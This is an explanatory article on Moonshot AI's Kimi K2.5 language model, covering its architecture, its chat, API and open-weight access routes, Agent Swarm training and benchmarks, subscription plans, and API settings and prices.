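# Kimi K2.5: access modes, API, prices and open-weight licence

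## Kimi K2.5 and the ways a language model is made available

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, an artificial intelligence company in Beijing, released on January 27, 2026. People could chat with it on the company's website or app, programmers could send it requests through a paid programming interface (API), and anyone with enough hardware could download the model and run it without Moonshot's help. These routes differ in who controls the software, who sees the data and who can end the service. Moonshot, for example, retired K2.5 from its API on August 31, 2026.

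Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in March 2023. Its chatbot and its family of models are both called Kimi. The models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. In April 2026 Moonshot was valued at $18 billion and its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported a valuation of about $50 billion by October and plans for a stock market listing in Hong Kong in early 2027.

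### What Moonshot built

Kimi K2.5 follows Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and K2 Thinking, a version released that November that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, noted on the day K2.5 was released that the K2 models handled only text. K2.5 also handles images, and the same model can answer with or without written reasoning.

Moonshot's researchers made Kimi K2.5 by taking a copy of K2 from near the end of its training and training it further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to the model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. K2 had already been trained on a separate 15 trillion tokens, all of them text, so K2.5's training includes both sets.

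Most of this training used passages of 4,096 tokens. A last stage increased the length from 32,768 tokens to 262,144, which became the model's context window, the most tokens it can handle in one request. Moonshot writes this as 256K, where K means 1,024. At the usual estimate of three quarters of an English word per token, the window holds a little under 200,000 words. The question, any attached documents and the answer must all fit inside it.

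The next stage was post-training, which turns a text predictor into something people can use. The researchers first gave the model example answers to imitate, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts based on an automatic score.

A separate component, MoonViT-3D, converts images into the same kind of internal data as text and passes them to the language model. For video, it processes frames in groups of four and averages each group, so a clip four times as long fits in the same window. The output is always text. According to *Kimi-K2.5*, a page by NVIDIA, which offered the model on its own servers, video input was experimental and only Moonshot's own interface supported it.

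### Large to store, cheaper to run

K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters (also called weights), the numbers a model learns in training. It uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters in every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token and sends the token through only the few with the highest scores. K2.5 has 384 experts per layer, and the router picks eight. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns these blocks a subject and training alone determines which tokens each one receives.

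The dimensions that NVIDIA lists imply that the experts contain nearly all of the 1.04 trillion parameters that Kimi Team report. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. There are 384 experts in each of 60 layers (a 61st layer is dense), which comes to roughly 1.01 trillion parameters. In each of these layers, a token passes through only eight chosen experts and one shared expert that every token uses, which come to about 24 billion parameters over the 60 layers. Other parts that all tokens use, such as the attention mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, account for most of the other 8 billion parameters used per token.

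All the experts still have to be in memory, because any of them may be used for the next token. The model therefore needs as much memory as other trillion-parameter models, but its arithmetic per token is closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, about a thirtieth of what a dense model of the same total size would need. This suits a company that serves thousands of people from one set of machines, because the customers share the fixed cost of the memory. It suits a single user much less well, which is probably one reason most people who want a model of this size use a copy on someone else's servers.

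### Three routes to a model

The easiest way to use the model is through its maker's own products. *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's launch announcement, describes four modes on Kimi.com and in the Kimi app, ranging from quick answers to a swarm of cooperating agents. Moonshot controlled nearly everything in these products, including the model version, the standing instructions that go with each conversation, and the tools the model could call. It could also replace the model at any time, and it could see conversations because they went to its servers. The company's coding tool, Kimi Code, is slightly different. It runs in the user's own terminal and Moonshot has published its source code, but it is only the front end, and a model of this size has to run on much larger machines.

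An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers, and the operator usually bills by the token. A developer who builds on an API controls the application, including what it sends to the model, how it uses the answers and what its users see, while the operator controls the model and the servers. The operator receives every request, including whatever the application's users typed, and those users may not know which company that is. The operator can also shut down the service. When Moonshot AI retired K2.5, calls to it began to fail with a "model not found" error, according to the company's changelog. Any application that still named the model stopped working until its developer changed the code.

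Users who download the weights can run the model without an outside operator. They choose the software, keep the data on their own machines, and can use the model for as long as their hardware lasts, even if Moonshot takes the files down. However, they have to pay for and maintain the machines and comply with the licence.

K2.5's weights were available at launch, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* confirms. A company can also introduce the access routes one at a time, as Moonshot did with a later model, K3. It offered K3 first through its products and API, and promised in *Kimi K3* to release the weights by July 27, 2026. Until then, developers could not inspect, modify or run K3 for themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

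Because the weights are published, another company, called a host, can also download them, run the model on its own servers and sell access through its own API. Customers use this like any other API, but their data goes to the host, and sometimes to more than one firm. For example, Microsoft offered K2.5 on its Azure cloud through a smaller company, Fireworks AI, and Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) warns customers that the two companies share data and that different compliance rules apply.

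Hosts can also withdraw a model or replace it with another. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced that from May 30, 2026 it would redirect requests for K2.5 to the newer and more expensive K2.6 (*Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*, 2026). Under that plan, applications using K2.5 on Cloudflare would have kept running, but with a different model and a larger bill. Open weights help even customers who never download them, because a customer who loses one host can look for another. Customers can also rent machines and run the files themselves. If a model's weights are private, its users have neither option once the maker and its partners stop serving it.

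### Open-weight and open source

Moonshot's announcement calls K2.5 "the most powerful open-source model to date". The Decoder and InfoQ's *Moonshot AI Releases Open-Weight Kimi K2.5 Model with Vision and Agent Swarm* call it open-weight, which is more exact. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever else the maker withholds and whatever the licence requires. Open source is a stricter standard because the release has to meet a public definition. The best-known definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. Its 2024 definition for AI requires the training code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights.

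K2.5 falls well short of that. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an entry in a database that records how much AI developers disclose, lists the finished model's weights as published but finds no base weights, meaning those from before post-training. It also lists no training data and notes that Moonshot's public code repository for the model contains no code. Outsiders can run K2.5, test it and train it further with what Moonshot released, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or examine its training data. Moonshot also added a condition for large commercial users to the permissive MIT licence.

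### Release dates

K2.5 was Moonshot's newest general model for less than three months. The company announced K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026) shows that the host offered it the same day. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, followed on July 16, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Model List*, a page of its API documentation, gives the retirement date. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) gives the date for K3.1 Pro.

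| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 |
| January 27, 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 (NVIDIA lists January 26) |
| April 20, 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6 |
| July 16, 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| August 31, 2026 | Moonshot retires K2.5 from its API |
| October 23, 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The one-day disagreement over K2.5 is probably a matter of time zones, since a morning in Beijing is still the previous evening in California.

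### Kinds of evidence

Much of what is known about K2.5 comes from Moonshot. Its announcements and price lists establish what the company offered and on what terms, but not how well the model worked. Moonshot ran many of the launch comparisons itself, and it says in a footnote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned nothing in about 10% of the vision tests, which Moonshot scored as wrong answers. Outside testers are a better guide to performance. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from an independent benchmarking firm, ranked the model first among open-weight models on release day, behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supports Moonshot's claim on that point. Technical documents are the best source on how an API behaves, but they can go out of date without notice. One page of Moonshot's documentation presents K3 as its most capable model, while another names K3.1 Pro as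 the flagship. Hosts' pages show what each host sold, but they are weak confirmation of anything about the model because hosts tend to copy the maker's description. NVIDIA's page even keeps Moonshot's phrase "our official API". A licence establishes what users must do, but not whether anyone enforces it. The weight files are the firmest evidence, because anyone can download them and count the parameters. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* observed that before K3's weights came out, no outside researcher could confirm even the model's size.

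## What Moonshot's announcement and help pages say about the four modes

Kimi.com and the Kimi app offered K2.5 in four modes: Instant, Thinking, Agent and Agent Swarm (still in beta). All four used the same model. Instant and Thinking differed in whether the model was set to write out its reasoning before answering. Agent added software that let the model use tools and produce files. Agent Swarm ran many copies of the model at once, which required more software and some special training.

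Moonshot wrote several of its longer help pages on the modes after releasing K2.6 in April 2026, so those pages may describe the later service more accurately than the one K2.5's first users had.

| Mode | Between request and answer | Tools | What the user gets | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | The model starts its answer at once | Not specified | Text in the conversation | Quick questions |
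| Thinking | The model writes out reasoning first | Not specified | Text in the conversation | Complex questions |
| Agent | The model plans, calls tools and checks the results | More than 20 | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, websites, reports | Research and content creation |
| Agent Swarm | A coordinator divides the task among sub-agents that work at the same time | Each sub-agent uses tools independently | The same kinds of output, often many files | Large searches, batch downloads, very long documents |

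### Instant and Thinking

In both chat modes, users typed a request, could attach files, images or videos, and saw the response as the model generated it. Kimi Team's product page lists no tools for these modes, but it lists research as a use of chat, so both modes could probably search the web.

In Thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning, and can try an approach, check it and start again. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for choosing the next one, so the reasoning can improve the answer. This can take a while. Kimi Team's technical report gives an average of about 25,000 tokens (nearly 19,000 words) per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where K2.5 got 96.1% right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average was about 14,000 tokens.

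Developers who run the model themselves can choose either Thinking or Instant mode. NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Thinking and 0.6 for Instant. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a lower value makes the model pick the most likely tokens more often. Kimi.com may have used other values.

K2.5 got its best scores with thinking off on all three versions of SWE-Bench that Moonshot used, a family of tests in which a model has to fix real problems in existing software. It scored 76.8% on Verified, 73.0% on Multilingual and 50.7% on Pro, each averaged over five runs. Kimi Team doesn't give a reason or the scores with thinking on, so the size of the difference is unknown. Perhaps long reasoning in advance matters less when a model can run the program and read the error messages. Moonshot also turned thinking off for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line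 work, but only because its way of handling long conversations in thinking mode didn't work with the test's software.

In the SWE-Bench tests, K2.5 could run commands and edit files, so the set-up was closer to an agent with thinking turned off than to a quick chat. These scores therefore don't show that Instant is the best choice for programming on Kimi.com.

### Agent

Agent mode is older than K2.5. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi Agent Mode*, the company launched it on September 26, 2025 as "OK Computer", when it ran on K2. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a piece of code, in a set format. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Kimi's agent has more than 20 tools, including a web browser, a file system,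 a terminal for running commands, image and audio generators, a source of financial data and a tool for putting websites online.

A user who asks for an online voting tool, for example, first sees the agent's plan. While the agent works, the user can follow its reasoning and tool calls, the websites it visits and the code it writes. If a step fails, the agent is supposed to change the plan and try again without help. At the end, the user can preview, download or share the finished website, along with a folder of intermediate files.

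Moonshot's main claim for K2.5 in this mode was that it does office work better. In the launch announcement, Kimi Team describe it adding comments to Word files, building financial models with pivot tables, writing equations in PDFs, and producing papers of 10,000 words and documents of 100 pages. They report improvements over K2 Thinking of 59.3% on an internal benchmark of office document quality and 24.3% on another of longer professional tasks. However, the text description of the chart showing these results gives 71.2% and 39.0%. These results are only weak evidence for the size of the improvement, because the tests are private and the figures are inconsistent.

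The tools are part of Moonshot's service. People who download the weights get a model trained to call tools, but they have to supply the browser, a place to run code and the software that connects them to the model.

### How a swarm divides a task

A single agent works through its steps one at a time, so a task with ten times as many look-ups takes roughly ten times as long. It also has to fit everything it reads into one context window. When the window fills up, the software must summarize or delete earlier material, and the agent may lose something it needs later.

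Agent Swarm deals with both limits by splitting up the work. A coordinating agent, which Moonshot calls the orchestrator, breaks the task into parts and creates a sub-agent for each. A sub-agent is another run of the model with its own instructions, tools and context window. The orchestrator creates the roles during the task, so neither Moonshot nor the user has to define them in advance. Moonshot's diagram includes an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker. The sub-agents work at the same time and send back their results without the full record of how they got them, so the orchestrator's context window fills much more slowly.

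K2.5's coordinator could direct up to 100 sub-agents and up to 1,500 tool calls, according to the launch announcement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the number of tool calls as "over 1,500", so 1,500 may not have been a strict limit. K2.6 later raised the maximum number of sub-agents to 300.

The best examples in that post are tasks that split naturally into independent parts. In one, the coordinator defined 100 subjects and gave each to a separate sub-agent to find its top three YouTube creators. In another, sub-agents collected more than 200 essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham and sorted them into six folders. In a third, they wrote sections of a 100-page literature review based on 40 PDFs.

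Moonshot also recommends the swarm for gathering different opinions, such as reviews of a product plan from the viewpoints of a sceptical investor, a product manager and an ethicist. It argues that separate agents can reach different conclusions, which avoids groupthink. Separate context windows do stop one sub-agent from copying another's answer, but the sub-agents all run on the same kind of model and probably share many of its blind spots. Agreement among three of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

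Moonshot called the K2.5 swarm an early research preview. It still planned to add direct communication between sub-agents and control over how many run at once. Without direct communication, sub-agents filling in different rows of a spreadsheet could interpret a column heading differently, and only the coordinator could notice. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, written after K2.6's release, tells users to switch back to a single agent for follow-up requests.

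### How Moonshot trained the coordinator

Developers can build a crude swarm with any model that calls tools by writing a program that divides the work. Moonshot says one of its employees tried this in June 2025 with a script that collected stock market news, and gave up after about 100 lines of rules. The company decided to train the model to decide how to divide the work itself.

Moonshot trains the coordinator with a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which changes only the coordinator's weights. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The coordinator receives their reports as outside information, much like search results.

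Kimi Team give two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. The first is that credit is hard to assign. If a swarm of thirty gets an answer wrong, it is unclear from the final score whether the coordinator divided the task badly or one sub-agent misread a web page. Training all of them on that score would also penalise sub-agents that did their jobs well. The second reason is stability, because a coordinator can't easily learn to manage sub-agents whose behaviour keeps changing. To save computation, the researchers began with small models as sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

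The coordinator's reward for a solution *y* to a task *x* has three parts:

`r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)`

The first part, r_parallel, rewards the coordinator for creating sub-agents. It prevents what Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the coordinator does everything alone. An untrained coordinator is likely to do this because a badly managed swarm performs worse than one agent. Without this reward, it may never use sub-agents enough to learn to manage a swarm well, which would perform better than working alone.

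If r_parallel were the only reward, the coordinator could collect it by creating dozens of sub-agents with pointless jobs, a failure that the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The second part of the reward, r_finish, is therefore given for subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

The coordinator could still set easy subtasks that add nothing to the answer. The third part, r_perf, discourages this by scoring the final result. The multipliers on the rewards for parallel work, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so only the quality of the result counts by the end.

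Kimi Team chose training tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searches across many sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. It never instructed the model in the prompts to work in parallel. The team reports that accuracy and the average number of agents at work both rose as training went on.

### Critical steps

The limits on those tasks depend on how Moonshot counts steps. If every step by every sub-agent counted, a swarm would gain nothing from working in parallel. Kimi Team instead count critical steps, an idea they take from the "critical path" in parallel computing, the longest chain of work that has to happen in order:

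`CriticalSteps = Σ (t = 1 to T) [ S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ]`

The formula divides a task into T stages. For each stage *t*, it adds the coordinator's own steps, S_main(t), usually one, to those of the sub-agent *i* that takes the most steps. The total is the sum over all stages. The other sub-agents add nothing to the total because they finish while the slowest is still working.

In an invented example, a task needs twelve look-ups of 10 steps each, so one agent takes 120 steps. A swarm assigns each look-up to a different sub-agent. Eleven sub-agents take 10 steps each, and one takes 14. The coordinator spends one step creating the sub-agents and one combining their answers. The total is 2 + 14 = 16 critical steps, a 7.5-fold reduction from 120.

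Splitting one of the 10-step look-ups in half would leave the total at 16. The coordinator can lower it only by shortening the 14-step job or its own two steps, so the measure doesn't reward it for creating sub-agents needlessly. The measure also doesn't show the total amount of work. The twelve sub-agents and the coordinator take 126 steps altogether, slightly more than the single agent, and all of those steps cost money.

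### Moonshot's tests of the swarm

Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp requires finding facts that are hard to locate on the web. WideSearch requires compiling long lists of items and is scored by F1, which combines the share of all correct items that were found with the share of listed items that are correct. Moonshot's own Swarm Bench includes open web searches, batch downloads, reading sets of more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

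| Test | Single K2.5 agent | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 77.9% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 76.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 45.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The largest gain is 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but most of it can be explained by the limits on the single agent's context. The single agent that scored 60.6% could not free up space in its context window, and any task that outgrew the window counted as a failure. When Kimi Team let a single agent clear its history and continue, it scored 74.9%. The swarm beat this fairer baseline by 3.5 points. The BrowseComp scores also come from single runs, so the swarm's half-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is weak evidence that it performs better.

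The help pages give quite different figures for BrowseComp. In both *Agent Swarm Capabilities* and Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, accuracy rises from 15.9% with one agent to 33.3% with a swarm, which takes about 40% fewer critical steps. Neither page explains the discrepancy. The lower scores may come from a stricter limit on steps or an earlier version of the model.

WideSearch is better evidence, because Moonshot did not design the test and averaged four runs. The swarm raised the score by 6.3 points on WideSearch and by 16.7 points on Swarm Bench, but Kimi Team say they designed Swarm Bench's tasks to reward parallel work, so it shows what the swarm does best.

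The speed comparison used the time each set-up needed to reach a given F1 score on WideSearch. To reach 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 times a reference duration and the swarm about 0.6 times, so the single agent took three times as long. To reach 70%, the single agent took more than 7 times the reference duration and the swarm about 1.6 times, so the single agent took about 4.5 times as long. The swarm's advantage grew with the target score, which makes sense if higher scores mostly require more look-ups.

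The technical report presents these ratios as savings in execution time. In the launch announcement, Kimi Team present the same range, 3 to 4.5, as a reduction in critical steps that translates into "up to 4.5×" less waiting. Reducing the number of steps doesn't necessarily reduce the time by the same factor, because a step that loads a slow website takes longer than one that adds two numbers, and the formula assumes that the servers can run every sub-agent at once.

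The announcement also reports that the swarm cut total runtime by 80% in internal tests, but doesn't describe the tasks. An 80% cut would make the swarm five times as fast, slightly more than the highest WideSearch speed-up of 4.5 times. The 80% may just be a rounding of the WideSearch result, since a 4.5-fold speed-up cuts runtime by 78%.

None of these tests shows whether a swarm is worth the extra computation. On BrowseComp, the coordinator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so a large swarm could do far more work than one agent. A fair test of efficiency would give both the same number of tokens. Comparing the trained coordinator with a K2.5 that has the same tools but not that training would also help, because the published scores don't separate the benefit of the training from that of having sub-agents. The tests are also weak evidence about tasks in which each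 step depends on the one before, such as tracking down a single bug, because a swarm has much less work to divide.

There were few independent checks at launch. AI Hackers (2026), a guide to AI coding tools, described the swarm for potential subscribers in early February but noted that its description was based only on Moonshot's claims, not on any use of the feature.

### Plans, credits and quotas

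Anyone could use K2.5 for free within limits, but at launch Moonshot offered the swarm only to "high-tier paid users", with some free credits. According to AI Hackers, this meant the $39 Allegretto plan and above.

Moonshot AI had three paid plans at launch: Moderato at $19 a month, Allegretto at $39 and Vivace at $199. AI Hackers recorded these prices on January 31, 2026, and VibeCodeHQ's *Kimi Code Pricing 2026* (2026) listed the same three on February 25. A fourth plan, Allegro at $99, appears in Moonshot's plan table of April 22, so Moonshot probably added it in March or April. The table dates from two days after K2.6's release. Its quotas are the closest available to the period when K2.5 was the newest model, but they may not exactly match what K2.5 users had.

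| Plan | Price per month | On sale in February 2026 | Agent tasks per month (April 22) | Swarm uses per month (April 22) | Swarm subtasks at once (April 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adagio | Free | Yes, as a free tier | 6 | None | None |
| Moderato | $19 | Yes | 60 | None | None |
| Allegretto | $39 | Yes | 150 | 50 | 4 |
| Allegro | $99 | Not listed | 360 | 120 | 4 |
| Vivace | $199 | Yes | 720 | 240 | 8 |

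New customers could pay less at first. Moderato had a seven-day free trial that required a card and renewed at $19. Moonshot also ran a chatbot called Kimmmmy, with which customers could negotiate the price of the first month. AI Hackers reported negotiated prices from $0.99 to $11.99 as of February 19.

The task numbers in the April table can't be added together, because by then Moonshot had moved its subscribers to a shared pool of credits. Each figure for Agent tasks estimates how many the pool would cover if a subscriber spent all of it on them. Originally, each feature had its own quota. On February 3, for example, Moderato included 20 deep research reports and 20 OK Computer tasks a month, and a subscriber who ran out of one couldn't use the other's allowance.

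Under the new system, each task uses credits in proportion to its input and output tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Membership Credit System Update*. A simple slide deck takes about 1–2% of a free user's credits and a deep research report 5–10%. Chat, Agent and Kimi Code all draw on the same balance, which resets monthly. If it runs out, tasks already under way finish, but new ones must wait for the reset or an upgrade. Moonshot also warns of limits over shorter periods, such as five hours or seven days.

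All three plans that include Agent Swarm allow exactly three times as many Agent tasks as swarm uses, so Moonshot apparently expected a typical swarm to consume about as much as three Agent tasks. *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says a swarm consumes "several times" as much as an Agent task, depending on the task and the number of sub-agents. The more expensive plans offered more swarms, but a subscriber who used the whole allowance on swarms would still pay between 78 and 83 cents for each.

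The limit on simultaneous subtasks could matter more to a subscriber than the monthly quota. Moonshot's table doesn't define "subtask". If it means one sub-agent's job, an Allegretto subscriber's swarm could create 100 sub-agents but run only four at a time. In the hypothetical example above, the twelve look-ups would then take three rounds, and the total would rise from 16 steps to at least 36. At 36 steps, the swarm would still be 3.3 times faster than a single agent, but that is less than half the speed-up the formula gives when all twelve look-ups run together.

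Moonshot's help pages also differ on which plans gave access to the swarm after K2.6's release. *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* lists Allegretto, Allegro and Vivace, which matches the plan table. *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists Moderato, Allegretto and Allegro, possibly because it describes plans for a different market.

Moonshot AI's *Pricing details* lists the same monthly prices and quotas in June 2026 as in April, with annual billing equivalent to $15, $31, $79 and $159 a month. TechRadar's *Kimi AI review*, published after K2.6's release, also lists the five plans and four modes. By October 19, Moonshot had replaced the paid plans for new customers with Plus, Pro, Max and Ultra at the same four monthly prices, and even the cheapest included a swarm, according to Moonshot AI's *Membership plans overview*. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans. Moonshot has since combined chat and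 Agent, and users now choose a model and how much it should think instead of choosing among four modes, according to Moonshot AI's *How to choose*.

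## What the API documents and price lists show

Until August 31, 2026, developers could build K2.5 into their own software through Moonshot's API. They got the model without the website's tools, chose settings for each request, and paid by the token. Moonshot AI's *Create Chat Completion*, a technical reference from July 2026, describes these settings most fully. Most of its examples use K2.6, but it has a separate entry for K2.5.

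### One request and its reply

A program sends each request to a fixed address, the path `/v1/chat/completions` on the server `api.moonshot.ai`. Each request includes an API key, a long secret string that Moonshot uses to identify which account to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can spend the account's money, so developers should keep it on a server and out of any app that users download.

The rest of the request is in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. For K2.5, only the `model` and `messages` fields were required.

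| Field | Value for K2.5 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `kimi-k2.5` | Which model answers |
| `messages` | A list of messages | The conversation so far |
| `thinking` | Enabled (default) or disabled | Whether the model reasons in writing first |
| `max_completion_tokens` | A number | The most tokens the model may write |
| `tools` | Up to 128 descriptions | Which tools the model may ask for |
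| `response_format` | Plain text (default), a JSON object or a JSON Schema | The form of the answer |
| `stream` | On or off (default) | Whether the output arrives piece by piece |

Each message has a role. A system message contains the developer's standing instructions, a user message contains a person's request, an assistant message contains something the model wrote earlier, and a tool message contains the result of a tool call. For a simple question, one user message is enough.

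The reply is also in JSON. The answer is in a field called `content`. With thinking on, the reasoning is in another field called `reasoning_content`, so an application can show the answer and hide the reasoning without having to separate them. The reply also includes the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens used.

The reasoning and the answer share one length limit, so if the reasoning uses it up, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. Moonshot AI's *Using Thinking Models*, a guide written for K2 Thinking and K2.6, recommends setting the limit to at least 16,000 tokens. That minimum may be too low for hard problems, since K2.5 averaged about 25,000 tokens on the AIME mathematics questions.

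The API doesn't carry messages over from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, the application has to send all the earlier messages again along with the new one, and Moonshot bills them as input each time. In a long conversation, most of the input is therefore text that the server has already processed.

### Switching from OpenAI or Anthropic

Moonshot copied the format of OpenAI's API, which many applications already use. A developer whose program uses OpenAI's software library can switch it to Kimi by changing the address, key and model name. Moonshot's API also accepts Anthropic's format, according to a copy of the K2.5 model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People can therefore use Kimi models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program.

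The model card recommends running the downloaded weights with vLLM, SGLang or KTransformers. vLLM and SGLang accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer could move from Moonshot's API to a private copy of K2.5 and keep most of the application unchanged.

On Moonshot's API, `"thinking": {"type": "disabled"}` turned thinking off. On vLLM and SGLang, this setting has a different name and goes in a different place. If a developer doesn't change it, the server will probably ignore the unrecognized field and leave thinking on, which makes answers slower and more expensive. OpenAI's library has no thinking setting, so developers had to add it through a field for extra options.

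That setting is the API's equivalent of choosing between Instant and Thinking on Kimi.com. The API had no separate Instant model, and a developer could turn thinking on or off for each request, even within a conversation.

Moonshot AI lists K2.5's temperature as fixed in an April 2026 table of API settings, though people who run the model elsewhere can choose it. A Tencent Cloud guide to K2.5 and K2.6 gives the fixed values as 1.0 with thinking and 0.6 without, which are also the usual recommendations. Any other value produces an error on K2.6, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, and K2.5 probably worked the same way. If so, an application written for OpenAI's API with a temperature of 0.2 would have failed on K2.5 until its developer removed the setting.

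Moonshot also limited each request to one answer, so a developer who wanted five versions of a slogan had to send five requests. The older K2 models allowed up to five answers per request. Moonshot doesn't explain these restrictions. It may have wanted to keep customers from choosing settings that the model handled badly.

### Tool calls

Tool calls work much as they do in Kimi's Agent mode, except that the developer's application runs the tools. The developer describes each available tool in the request, including its name, purpose and inputs. If the model calls a tool, its reply contains the tool's name and the input values, such as `get_weather` and "Beijing". The application runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back.

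*Using Thinking Models* includes a complete program that writes a daily news report this way. The model can get the date, search for the day's news, and search again if needed. The program stops after ten rounds to prevent an endless loop of tool calls.

In such a loop, Moonshot AI advises developers to send back the model's reasoning along with its tool calls. Suppose the model searches for a company's revenue as the first step in a comparison with a competitor. If the application deletes the reasoning, the next request includes the revenue figure but not the plan to compare it. With K2.6, omitting the reasoning doesn't cause an error but may lead to worse results.

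Thinking also limits the developer's control over tools. A request can normally force the model to use a particular tool, but with thinking on, K2.6 accepts only two settings, one that lets the model decide and one that forbids tools. Moonshot says a forced choice could conflict with the model's reasoning, which might have led to a different tool.

Thinking mode also conflicted with Moonshot's built-in web search tool, `$web_search`. Moonshot's K2.6 guide calls the two temporarily incompatible and suggests turning thinking off before searching. APIYI, which resells access to models, lists the same restriction for K2.5 and describes it as official.

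The conflict seems to come from that particular search tool, because Moonshot tested K2.5 on web research with thinking on. Moonshot's news program also uses web search with thinking on, but it gets the search tool from another part of the API and treats it like any other tool. A developer could therefore use that version or connect a different search engine. In its K2.6 guide, Moonshot now advises against using its web search at all for now, because it is updating the tool.

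### Building an agent or a swarm

Agent and Agent Swarm were not available as settings in the API. The API reference's entry for K2.5 adds only the model name and the thinking switch to the fields that all the chat models share, and none of these fields starts an agent or a swarm. Moonshot's price list mentions "agent tasks", but this appears to mean that the model can call tools. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code Pricing Explained* (2026), which covers a later coding model, lists Swarm as a membership benefit, not as part of the API.

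For a single agent, a developer needs little more than the tool loop above and the tools themselves. A swarm takes more work. The developer could define a tool, such as `create_subagent`, that takes a set of instructions. Each time the coordinator called it, the application would start a separate conversation with K2.5, run that conversation's tool loop, and return only the final report to the coordinator. The application would also have to run these conversations at the same time, restart any that failed, and stop any that went on too long.

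K2.5's training as a coordinator is part of its weights, so it should also help in a swarm that a developer builds. But Moonshot trained the model with its own tools and instructions, and the model might coordinate less well with different ones. Moonshot's published swarm scores therefore do not reliably predict a developer's results through the API. The developer would also pay for every sub-agent's tokens.

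### Images, video and structured answers

To send an image, a program converts the file to text (base64 encoding) and puts it in a message with the question. It can also upload the file once and then refer to it by an identification number. The K2.6 guide sets no limit on the number of images but limits the whole request to 100 megabytes. Base64 makes files about a third larger, so a request can hold about 75 megabytes of images. Links to images on the web don't work.

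Video works the same way, and uses more tokens when the system samples more frames or the frames have a higher resolution. Moonshot AI advises against images above 4K resolution and video above 1080p, because the extra detail slows processing without improving the model's understanding. Developers can use the API to estimate the token count before they send a large file.

K2.5 can reply in JSON when another program will read the answer. A company processing invoices, for example, might want only the supplier, date and total. In the simpler version, the API guarantees valid JSON, but the developer has to describe the fields in the instructions. In the stricter version, the developer supplies a JSON Schema, which lists the fields and the type of data each can hold, and the API makes the answer follow it. Neither version checks whether the values are correct.

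Developers could also write the first few characters of the answer and have the model continue from there, a feature Moonshot calls Partial Mode. They could use it to make the model start with code instead of an introduction, or to finish an answer that had reached the length limit.

### Prices per token

Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing* listed pre-tax prices per million tokens of $0.60 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $3.00 for output. Moonshot billed reasoning as output, even if the application never displayed it. There was no monthly fee.

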